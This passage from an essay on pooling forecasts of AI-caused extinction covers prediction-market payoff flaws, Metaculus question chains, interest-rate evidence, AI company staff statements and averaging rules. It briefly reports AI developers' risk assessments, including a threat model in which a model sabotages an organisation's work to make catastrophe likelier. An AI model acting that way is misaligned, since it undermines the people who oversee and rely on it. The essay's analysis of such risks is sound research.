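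Questions about harm would be better tests. One LEAP question is whether an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031, and both experts and superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance. We would learn more about who judges AI risk well from even a handful of results on questions like this than from another year of benchmark scores.

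## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Cooke's formula gives more weight to people with a good record, and a prediction market is supposed to do the same automatically. Traders who are often right gain money, and with it more influence over the price. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet that it will happen.

### Current prices and forecasts

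People trade with real money on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes high-volume, lightly regulated markets on important world events. Manifold's users mostly trade with a play currency called mana, and Metaculus has no trading.

In June 2026, a Manifold market by Dillard on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* gives early 2025 prices for two markets with a 2030 deadline, one by the user Martin Randall and one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is highly likely. The busiest Metaculus question on the subject, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), covers extinction from any cause.

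| Site and author | Event | Figure | Participants | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Dillard | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| Manifold, Yudkowsky | AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | 13% | not given | early 2025 |
| Manifold, Randall | AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | 5% | not given | early 2025 |
| Metaculus, lbiii | AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
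| Metaculus, will_aldred | humans extinct five years after AGI | 2% | 142 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus, jzima | humans extinct before 2100, any cause | 1% | about 1,700 | November 2025 |

The table has no real-money price, but any such price would have the flaw described next, which is easiest to see with dollars.

### Why nobody should buy the extinction side

Suppose an exchange sells two contracts due in ten years. One pays $1 if AI has killed everyone by then, and the other pays $1 if it hasn't. Together they cost $1, so if the extinction contract costs q, the survival contract costs 1 − q. People usually read q as the probability of extinction.

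The extinction contract is worthless to its holder, who can't spend the dollar. The survival contract does pay, but it locks up money for ten years. Its value today is

value = (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

where p is the trader's own probability of extinction, r is the yearly return she could earn elsewhere and T is the number of years. If she believes 3% and could earn 4%, the value is 0.97 / 1.48, or about 0.65. She will buy survival only if it costs less than that, which means an extinction price above about 35%. She won't buy extinction at any price. Anywhere between 0 and 35%, she has no reason to trade.

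A trader's belief about extinction has little to do with whether she stays out of the market. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible would stay out at any price up to 32%. Over the 73 years to 2100, a trader who puts the probability at 3% would stay out at any price up to 94%, so we can learn almost nothing about her belief from Manifold's 14%.

An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes. At interest rate i, a winning contract pays $(1 + i)^T instead of $1.

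| Interest on stakes | Value of the survival contract | Extinction prices at which she won't trade |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | 0–35% |
| 3% | 0.88 | 0–12% |
| 4% | 0.97 | 0–3% |

Even full interest only corrects prices that are too high. If the price is 1%, a trader who thinks the risk is 3% still can't gain by betting on extinction. A trader who thinks it is 0.1% will keep betting on survival as long as another trader or an automated market maker takes the other side. The price would therefore drift towards the lowest estimate among traders with enough money, rather than the average.

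Long Bets, a site for long-running charitable wagers, already invests the stakes. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* gives 3% a year as an optimistic guess at the return. But the site requires even odds, so a bet there could at most show whether someone puts the risk above or below 50%. A charity can't spend its winnings after extinction either.

Traders who bet on extinction can profit by selling before it happens. For example, someone could buy at 5% and sell at 10% a year later. Yudkowsky designed his market around this kind of resale. It ends in 2027 without a yes or no answer, so traders are betting on how the price will move before then. However, whoever buys at 10% also needs a later buyer, and eventually there won't be one. If all traders reasoned this through, none would pay anything for the extinction side. Otherwise, the price depends on what traders expect others to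 pay.

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* suggests that the gap between Yudkowsky's 13% and Randall's 5% may come from these different incentives, or from Yudkowsky's sympathisers finding his market first. Prices for different dates don't fit together well either. In early 2025, Manifold's prices for AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%, which would mean that the risk nearly vanishes after 2060. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls", which seems right.

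### Points that only survivors can enjoy

Metaculus avoids the lock-up problem because nobody stakes anything, but its points have the same flaw. They are based on a logarithmic score, which normally rewards honesty. Someone who believes p and enters q expects

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

and this is highest when q = p. If she doesn't care about her score after extinction, the first term disappears. What remains is highest at q = 0, whatever she believes. Suppose she thinks the risk is 30%. If humanity survives, entering 30% scores −0.36 and entering 1% scores −0.01, so 1% is the better entry in every world where she can look at her points.

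It is hard to say how many users act on this incentive to enter low numbers. Hardly anyone forecasting now will be checking a Metaculus score in 2100, so even a slight preference for honesty should outweigh the reward. The mean on lbiii's question was 19.1% in January 2025, so some people do enter high numbers. The incentive is probably stronger for questions that close in a few years. It is safest to treat the Metaculus figure for 2100 as an unscored poll of volunteers who like forecasting.

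### Do the Metaculus forecasts agree with one another?

Metaculus also has a series of three questions about near-extinction from AI. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay 2018), is about a fall of that size within five years. The second is whether such a catastrophe would be due to AI, and the third is whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of an AI disaster that kills nearly everyone.

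| Date of the forecasts | 10% fall by 2100 | Due to AI | Reduces population by 95% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| latest | 35% | 25% | 45% | 3.9% |

The latest answers date from November 2025 for the first question (413 forecasters), June 2026 for the second (468) and March 2025 for the third (241). The October 2024 figures come from Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. The third answer fell from 68% to 45% while the number of forecasters rose by only 15, so it isn't very stable.

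The chain gives a 3.9% chance that AI causes a 95% fall in population, and jzima's question gives a 1% chance of extinction from any cause. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive. On another Metaculus question, 44 forecasters put the chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million at 22%. Multiplying 3.9% by 0.22 gives 0.9%, so the difference between the two events can explain the entire gap. However, the 22% covers disasters of every kind, and an AI that had killed 95% of humanity might be more likely than a virus to kill the survivors.

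The mismatch used to be much larger. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reported a forecast of 0.3% on the direct question, while the chain implied 12.16%. Applying today's 22% to that chain gives 2.7%, which is still nine times the direct forecast, so the difference in the events covered could explain less than half of that gap on a log scale. Weighting forecasters by their track records lowered the chain's estimate to 3.66%, which suggests that much of the rest came from differences in who answered each question.

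Two other figures are still hard to reconcile with the rest. The forecast on lbiii's question is a 2% chance that AI cuts the population below 5,000, twice the 1% forecast for extinction from any cause. Both can be right only if a few thousand people would often survive such a collapse until 2100, or if rounding exaggerates the gap. In early 2025, forecasters also put the existential risk at 50% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving by 2030, which together imply a risk of at least 25%. Existential risk covers more than extinction, but that probably doesn't explain a figure twelve times the 2% forecast.

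Multiplying medians also gives only an approximate result, and individual forecasters disagree widely. The middle half of answers ran from 10% to 60% on the first question, 15% to 75% on the second and 13% to 86% on the third. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives 39%.

### Bets paid in advance

A person who expects extinction can profit from a bet if the other side pays first. Caplan, an economist who considers Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, paid him $100 in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

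Doubling $100 over 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. If he could earn 2% elsewhere, he breaks even when

(1 − p) × 200 / 1.02^13 = 100

which gives p = 35%. Accepting the bet therefore shows that he thought the risk was below 35%, which nobody doubted. A stingier repayment would have told us more.

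He also needs Yudkowsky to repay him. With a 20% chance of default, the break-even risk drops from 35% to 19%, and an observer can't tell whether a lender fears extinction or default. Putting the $200 in escrow would remove the default risk, but Yudkowsky would then have locked up more money than he received, making the advance pointless.

The bet isn't good evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs either. He commented that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. Caplan had won all his public bets and Yudkowsky had just lost two, so Yudkowsky wanted the luckier bettor to bet on survival.

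### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

A market can also pay out before anyone knows the answer. In the design that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people forecast one at a time, and each can see the earlier forecasts. After every forecast there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else gets a payment based on the final forecast f:

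payment = f × ln(new / old) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))

Here "old" is the previous person's forecast and "new" is the current forecaster's. Raising a forecast from 2% to 5% earns 0.026 if the market closes at 6%, and loses 0.012 if it closes back at 2%. People can collect their winnings within days. Like reciprocal scoring, the method rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts, but it also lets later forecasters build on what earlier ones knew.

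Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that all participants would agree if they had the same information, and that each has some evidence that is independent of the others', given the true answer. Neither assumption fits AI risk well. The XPT's participants shared their arguments for four months and still disagreed, and many people get their evidence from the same few books and papers.

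*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, and compares such a market to a bubble with no underlying value. It describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, where prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took too long, so the organisers paid traders according to final prices. The market's accuracy doesn't support this payment rule, because traders thought they were betting on the replications. To test the rule, organisers would have to tell participants about it in advance, then compare their forecasts with outcomes the organisers already know.

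### Smaller and nearer disasters

Bets on smaller disasters avoid most of the payoff problem, because most of the winners would be alive to collect. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* proposes using Manifold markets on AI disasters of different sizes, since the frequency of plagues and wars falls in a fairly regular way as the death toll rises.

Extrapolating from forecasts of smaller AI disasters to catastrophes is risky. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. If the probability keeps falling by the same factor for every tenfold rise in deaths, an event that kills 800 million people has a probability of about 0.03%. Measuring size in dollars instead, with each death counted as $10 million, gives 2.4%, about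 ninety times as high. Manifold's prices at the time were even less usable. They made an AI disaster that killed at least 10,000 people slightly more likely than one that killed at least 1,000 (56% against 55%), which is impossible.

Another option is to forecast the probability of a near-term event, then multiply it by the chance of extinction if that event happens. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* has prices for the second step. They include a 34% chance that AI cuts the human population below 5,000 if a certain kind of AI disempowerment happens by 2030, and an 8% chance if it doesn't. Only two people had traded. More traders wouldn't solve the problem, because the second step is still a bet on extinction.

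### Interest rates as evidence

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for investors' beliefs in the bond market. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to become very rich. Either belief should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A blog post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish states the rule as

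r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they won't be alive), g is economic growth and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. US 30-year real rates ended 2022 at 1.6%, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors weren't expecting either explosive growth or a high risk of extinction within 30 to 50 years.

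The method can only detect large risks. A yearly extinction risk of 0.3% adds about 0.3 percentage points to ρ. Spread evenly until 2100, the safety leaders' 25% would add 0.4 points and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% about 0.005. All five estimates in the working set would therefore add at most 0.4 points, while the US 30-year rate moved by more than 1.6 points between March and December 2022. A 50% risk within ten years would add about 7 points. Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data never rose above 5%, so investors clearly didn't believe the risk was that high.

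Investors could still be wrong. Normally a trader who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it, but one who bets on higher interest rates because of extinction risk gains only if other investors become worried before extinction happens. If they don't, rates stay low until then and the bet never pays off.

More recent work makes interest rates harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. If all 30 drops in that chance had lasted, they would add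 up to 2.9 points a year, more than the real interest rate at the end of 2022, so something else probably explains much of the fall in yields.

Inequality could keep interest rates low even if AI speeds up growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Fear of a disaster that people would survive can also lower rates, because it makes them save more. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence against AI risk than they seemed in 2022.

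Andrews and Farboodi also show that the chance of extinction cancels out when we compare the prices of two assets that pay on the same day, since neither is worth anything if everyone is dead. The survival contract pays in exactly the cases where a safe bond due on the same day is worth having, so the two should cost the same, and we learn nothing from the contract's price that we couldn't learn from the bond's.

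### When to include these figures in a pool

A pooled estimate should exclude Manifold's extinction prices. Treating them as an opinion poll would require each trader's own probability, which the price doesn't provide. The estimate should also exclude interest rates, although they are a fair check on whether investors share a forecast of very high risk within a decade.

The Metaculus estimate of 2% for AI extinction can be included as a volunteer poll, with a range of 0.9% to 4%, or about 0.8 either way in log-odds. The lower end is the chain multiplied by 22%, and the upper end assumes that every 95% fall in population ends in extinction. The range covers only the platform's inconsistencies, not bias from its scoring or its mix of participants. The direct question and the chain should count as one source, since many of the same people probably answered both.

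If the target is an AI catastrophe instead, Metaculus is more useful, because most forecasters would survive a disaster that kills 10% of people and could still be credited for accurate forecasts. Multiplying the first two steps of the chain gives 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%, compared with 5% from LEAP's experts. The same product was 13% in early 2025, so the range for this estimate should be at least as wide as 9–13%.

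## Statements by AI companies and their staff

Unlike Metaculus users, who answer a written question with a closing date, AI companies' leaders and staff mostly choose their own words. But they work with models the public hasn't seen, which is a good reason not to ignore their statements.

### An interview, a post, a safety assessment and a share offering

On 17 September 2025, an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, so either "badly" covers much more than extinction or he was speaking loosely. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he had put the risk that "this will go wrong"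 at "maybe 10% or 20%". He may have become more worried since then, or he may have had a different event in mind.

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed with him and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger gave a clear event and deadline, but only a minimum probability.

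A week earlier, Anthropic had released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the accompanying safety assessment, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its filing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning does not include a probability.

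| Statement | Outcome | Scope | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | all AI, no end date | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | all AI, next ten years | above 10% |
| System card, September 2026 | catastrophic harm from misalignment | Anthropic's present models | "low" |
| Share offering, October 2026 | anything that could hurt shareholders, including existential catastrophe | the company and its industry, no end date | no number |

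### How "above 10%" fits with "low"

Hubinger's post seems to contradict his employer's assessment, but he agreed with both. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as adding that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which he thinks could arise once AI systems start improving themselves. Roughly:

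P(extinction within ten years) = risk from present models + P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(extinction | superintelligence)

Suppose present models carry a 0.1% risk of killing everyone, and superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 0.1% + 50% × 20% = 10.1%. If present models were perfectly safe, the total would still be 10%.

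Hubinger had also been an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report described the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible".

Such a rating is hard to convert into a probability. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated four threats, including sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organisation's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's example of a serious case is sabotage that raises the chance of catastrophe by half. If that chance were 5%, sabotage would raise it to 7.5%. Anthropic rated this threat "very low but not negligible" without giving a number. If we read that as a 1% chance of sabotage, it adds 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Reading it as a 1% chance of catastrophe would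 overstate the added risk by a factor of 40.

Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its own systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk there would be if all developers had similar models and practices. Neither is the total risk from the AI that companies actually build, which a pooled estimate requires.

Even a change in the rating is hard to interpret. Anthropic moved its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that it raised the rating because it had become less certain.

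Formal reports have the advantage that outsiders can check their reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic didn't adequately support its February rating of the risk from AI that automates research as "very low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through the August arguments one by one and rejects several, though he agrees that the risk from present models is probably low. Amodei gave no argument for his 25% estimate, so nobody can review it in this way.

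### Motives in both directions

Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the motive behind Amodei's warnings. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an exchange in which Amodei complained of an "outrageous lie".

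Companies also have customers and investors to reassure. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and are more frightened in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that the more senior employees are, the more they tend to worry. If both are right, leaders' public figures are lower than what they privately believe. However, outsiders can't check what people say in private, and Coxon was explaining his own decision to resign.

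Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that by June 2025 at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Giving up such a job is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. Colleagues who stay because they think the risk is small don't usually say so publicly.

Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic's share offering. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. If it was a blunder, he probably said what he believed even though it hurt the company, but if it was marketing, his real estimate may be lower.

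Readers of Anthropic's share offering also disagree about how it describes AI's risks. Companies must tell investors what could go wrong, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls them the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about risks to everyone else. The length of the risk section is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because lawyers have good reason to list any risk that shareholders might sue over.

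We can't tell whether to adjust a leader's number up or down unless we know which motive dominates. If Amodei's incentives double the odds he states, his public 25% implies a private estimate of about 14%. If they halve the odds, it implies 40%. The factor of two is a guess, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Which numbers reach the public

Even if everyone spoke frankly, the published numbers would be unrepresentative, because journalists are more likely to quote a striking estimate than a dull one. Suppose a company has 100 researchers with the private estimates below, and each researcher's chance of being quoted is proportional to their estimate. A researcher who says 50% is then 50 times as likely to be quoted as one who says 1%.

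| Private estimate | Researchers | Share of quotations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 6% |
| 5% | 30 | 23% |
| 10% | 20 | 31% |
| 20% | 8 | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 15% |

Counting each quotation once, instead of each researcher once, raises the median estimate of AI catastrophe risk from 5% to 10% and the mean from 6.5% to 16.9%. The ten most worried researchers supply 40% of the quotations.

If journalists followed this rule, the bias would be easy to remove, because the harmonic mean of many quoted estimates (1 divided by the average of 1/p) would be 6.5%, the true mean. But nobody knows what rule they actually follow. For example, an outlet that wants to mock the subject might quote the lowest estimate it can find.

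News coverage repeats a handful of high figures. The *Axios* article on the extinction debate lists Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's estimate of as high as 20% and Amodei's 25%. An earlier *Axios* report on Amodei, from 2025, also included Musk's figure. Lists like these omit Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, because he gave no number. The 2025 report quotes him as calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high", though he was optimistic about avoiding disaster.

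Wide attention to a warning doesn't necessarily mean there is new evidence either. Coxon's post got over 100 million views, but Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had made similar warnings at least four times since 2023.

Journalists can also make an estimate more extreme by paraphrasing it. Nolan describes Amodei's 10–25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's own words, quoted in the first section, could also describe a disaster that people survive. Anyone collecting these figures should check the original wording and count repeated reports of one remark as a single estimate.

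### Do company staff forecast differently from other experts?

LEAP offers a rough check on whether working for an AI company changes people's forecasts, because everyone on its panel answered the same questions and no journalist chose whose answers to report. Of the 76 industry experts on the panel at its launch, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of industry experts, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists on AI progress, two groups at a time. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%, and the institute concluded that the groups largely expected the same future.

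Company leaders publicly predicted much faster change than LEAP's experts did. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That May he said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Musk put the chance of AI exceeding the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 at about 100%.

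So working in the industry doesn't by itself seem to produce forecasts like the leaders'. The leaders may have stronger incentives to promise rapid progress, or people who expect it may be more likely to run AI companies. The leaders may also have been closer to the truth, since Todd found that LEAP's panellists underestimated progress up to 2026.

The test could easily have missed a difference between staff of the five companies and other experts, because those staff were only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group (26%). If their average answer on a question had been 30 percentage points above that of the other 56, the whole group's average would have risen by only 8 points. A percentage based on 20 people also has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

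The comparison also covers AI progress rather than danger. ESPAI's median estimates of danger were the same for industry and academia, but most AI researchers in industry don't work at the few companies building the most advanced models.

### Whether to include company statements in the pool

The simplest option is to leave these statements out. This loses whatever insiders have learned from unreleased models, but it avoids having to guess which event the speaker meant, what their motives were, and how the press's choice of which statements to report affects the sample.

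Each statement can also be counted as one person's estimate, but this is reasonable only if it gets one person's weight. Adding one answer of 25% to the 1,321 in ESPAI would leave the median at 5% and raise the mean by less than 0.01 percentage points. Adding Amodei's 25% to the working set as a sixth source would raise the simple average from 7.1% to 10.1%, because he would count as much as all 1,321 researchers.

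A better option is to survey staff anonymously. An outside organiser could ask a random sample of each company's research staff for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. To measure the effect of incentives, the organiser could promise anonymity to a random half and tell the other half that their answers would appear under their names. The difference in median log-odds between the halves would estimate how much being named changes people's answers, provided that similar people in each half agreed to take part.

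Staff who don't trust the promise could answer with the help of a coin. Each person tosses it in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether they put the risk at 10% or more. The organiser can then work out the share s who really do:

s = 2 × (share saying "yes") − 1

Suppose a survey asks staff whether they put the risk at 10% or more, and each person privately flips a coin, says "yes" on heads and answers truthfully on tails. If 70% say "yes", then an estimated 40% of the staff put the risk at 10% or more, but no single "yes" reveals that person's view. The margin of error is nearly twice as wide as in a direct survey. Anonymity also can't correct for bias from who chose to work at these companies.

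The working set contains no company statements because each of its five figures is the median of a group that answered a fixed question. Hubinger's statement comes closest to usable. Extinction within ten years is also extinction by 2100, so his answer to the target question must be above 10%. But a minimum can't be averaged as if it were an estimate, and his post became famous partly because the number was so high. It is better to report his figure beside the pooled one, with his name and exact words. Until someone runs an anonymous survey of company staff, their views are best included through panels such as LEAP, where they answer the same questions as everyone else.

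## Choosing a rule for combining the estimates

Two analysts who use the same sources can still publish very different risk estimates if they combine the figures differently. Common rules for combining the five estimates in the working set give results from 0.6% to 7.1%. The theory of merging expert opinions, which Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed in *Combining Probability Distributions*, has never produced one rule for every case. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, write that "no single process is best in all circumstances". The best choice depends on why the sources disagree and how the result will be used.

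### The rules and what they give

Suppose n sources give the probabilities p1 to pn, with log-odds L1 to Ln. The arithmetic mean, which statisticians call the linear pool, is

pooled p = (p1 + ... + pn) / n

If the number of answers is even, the median is halfway between the two middle answers. A trimmed mean drops the same number of answers from the top and the bottom and averages the rest.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives the same result:

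pooled L = (L1 + ... + Ln) / n

Either kind of average can have weights. Each source gets a weight w, the weights add up to 1, and the formulas become

pooled p = w1 × p1 + ... + wn × pn

pooled L = w1 × L1 + ... + wn × Ln

The weights might reflect past accuracy, sample size or the analyst's own judgment.

Extremizing takes the average log-odds and multiplies it by a factor d greater than 1:

pooled L = d × (average of the log-odds)

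This pushes the result away from 50%. With d = 2, for example, odds of 1 to 10 become 1 to 100.

| Rule | All five estimates | Without the safety leaders' 25% | Without the superforecasters' 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.1% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Median | 3.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Trimmed mean (one answer off each end) | 3.3% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
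| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The table uses the original figures, which are answers to different questions, so it only shows how the rules behave. None of the results is an estimate of the risk of AI extinction.

The superforecasters' 0.38% hardly affects the arithmetic mean. If it were 0.0038%, the arithmetic mean would still be 7.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.3%. Dropping any one of the three middle figures changes the arithmetic mean by at most 1.3 percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by less than half a point.

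### When one source is right but nobody knows which

The linear pool is exactly right if one source has the correct probability, the others add no information, and the analyst has no idea which source is correct. Each source is then equally likely to be the correct one, so the law of total probability gives the plain average. The 2021 essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that decisions depend on probabilities rather than log-odds.

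Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge. One puts the chance that it collapses today at 50%, and the other at one in a billion. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 32,000, and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25%. If either engineer could be right, the expected number of deaths depends on the arithmetic mean, so the bridge should close even though 1 in 32,000 might sound safe enough to cross.

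The linear pool also keeps related probabilities consistent. If one source gives 1% to extinction caused by AI and 9% to disempowerment without extinction, and another gives 9% and 1%, both put the total risk at 10%. The arithmetic means are 5% and 5%, which also add up to 10%. Averaging log-odds gives 3.1% for each outcome, or only 6.1% in total. Rescaling the probabilities of all the outcomes to add up to 100% raises the total only to 6.4%, and makes the pooled figure for extinction depend on which other outcomes the analyst asked about.

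A 1980 proof, cited in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), shows that the linear pool is the only rule for combining probability distributions that has both of two simple properties. If all the sources agree, the pool gives their common answer, and the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the sources gave for that event.

The main weakness of the mean is that one absurdly high answer can largely determine it. A commenter on the essay imagines nine people who give a lottery ticket a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. We know the tenth person is wrong because we know how lotteries work. With AI extinction, people disagree about whether the 25% is more like the tenth person's answer or the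 worried engineer's.

### Updating and past performance

Averaging log-odds has a property called external Bayesianity. If new evidence multiplies every source's odds by the same factor, the result is the same whether the sources update before pooling or the analyst updates the pooled estimate afterwards.

For example, suppose a discovery doubles everybody's odds of an AI catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds for the working set rises from 3.2% to 6.3% whether the update comes before or after pooling. The linear pool rises from 7.1% to 12.0% if the update is applied to each source first, but to 13.2% if it is applied directly to the pooled figure. This discrepancy is a nuisance for anyone who publishes a pooled figure that others will later adjust.

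The property is less useful if the evidence also shows which forecasters are better. The XPT's AI experts, for example, gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI results that later occurred. If an analyst responds by giving the experts more weight, the combining rule has changed, so the order of combining and updating can affect the answer.

The better argument for averaging log-odds is its record on geopolitical questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Averaging log-odds was more accurate than both the mean and the median, and extremizing improved accuracy further.

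Metaculus has enough resolved questions for a similar comparison. The table covers 899 yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts. For each rule, it shows the geometric mean of the probabilities the rule assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Rule | Probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 67.6% |
| Median | 68.3% |
| Average log-odds | 69.1% |
| Average log-odds, extremized by 1.55 | 70.5% |
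| Average log-odds, extremized away from 36% | 71.2% |

The differences are small. Without the extra weight for recent forecasts, averaging log-odds scores 66.4%, so deciding whose forecasts to count, and how much, mattered more than choosing among the first three rules. The factor of 1.55 was also chosen with hindsight and was close to the best possible one for these questions. In an earlier test on 847 questions, a factor of 2.5 made the log-odds average worse.

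About 36% of the 899 questions resolved "yes", so they provide little evidence about events that most people consider very unlikely. The mean and the geometric mean of odds are close when the answers lie between 10% and 90%, but differ greatly when some answers are below 1%.

Another commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* used a simulation to show why averaging log-odds might work. In the simulation, evidence about an event arrives gradually, and each expert looks at it once, at a random time. Those who look later know everything the earlier ones knew and more, and their forecasts tend to be further from the 50% starting point. Averaging log-odds does better because it gives these extreme forecasts more influence. In the working set, however, the most extreme figure, 0.38%, dates from 2022, and the least extreme, 25%, is the most recent. The simulation therefore doesn't justify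 lowering the pooled figure by giving the 0.38% more influence.

### Outliers and strategic answers

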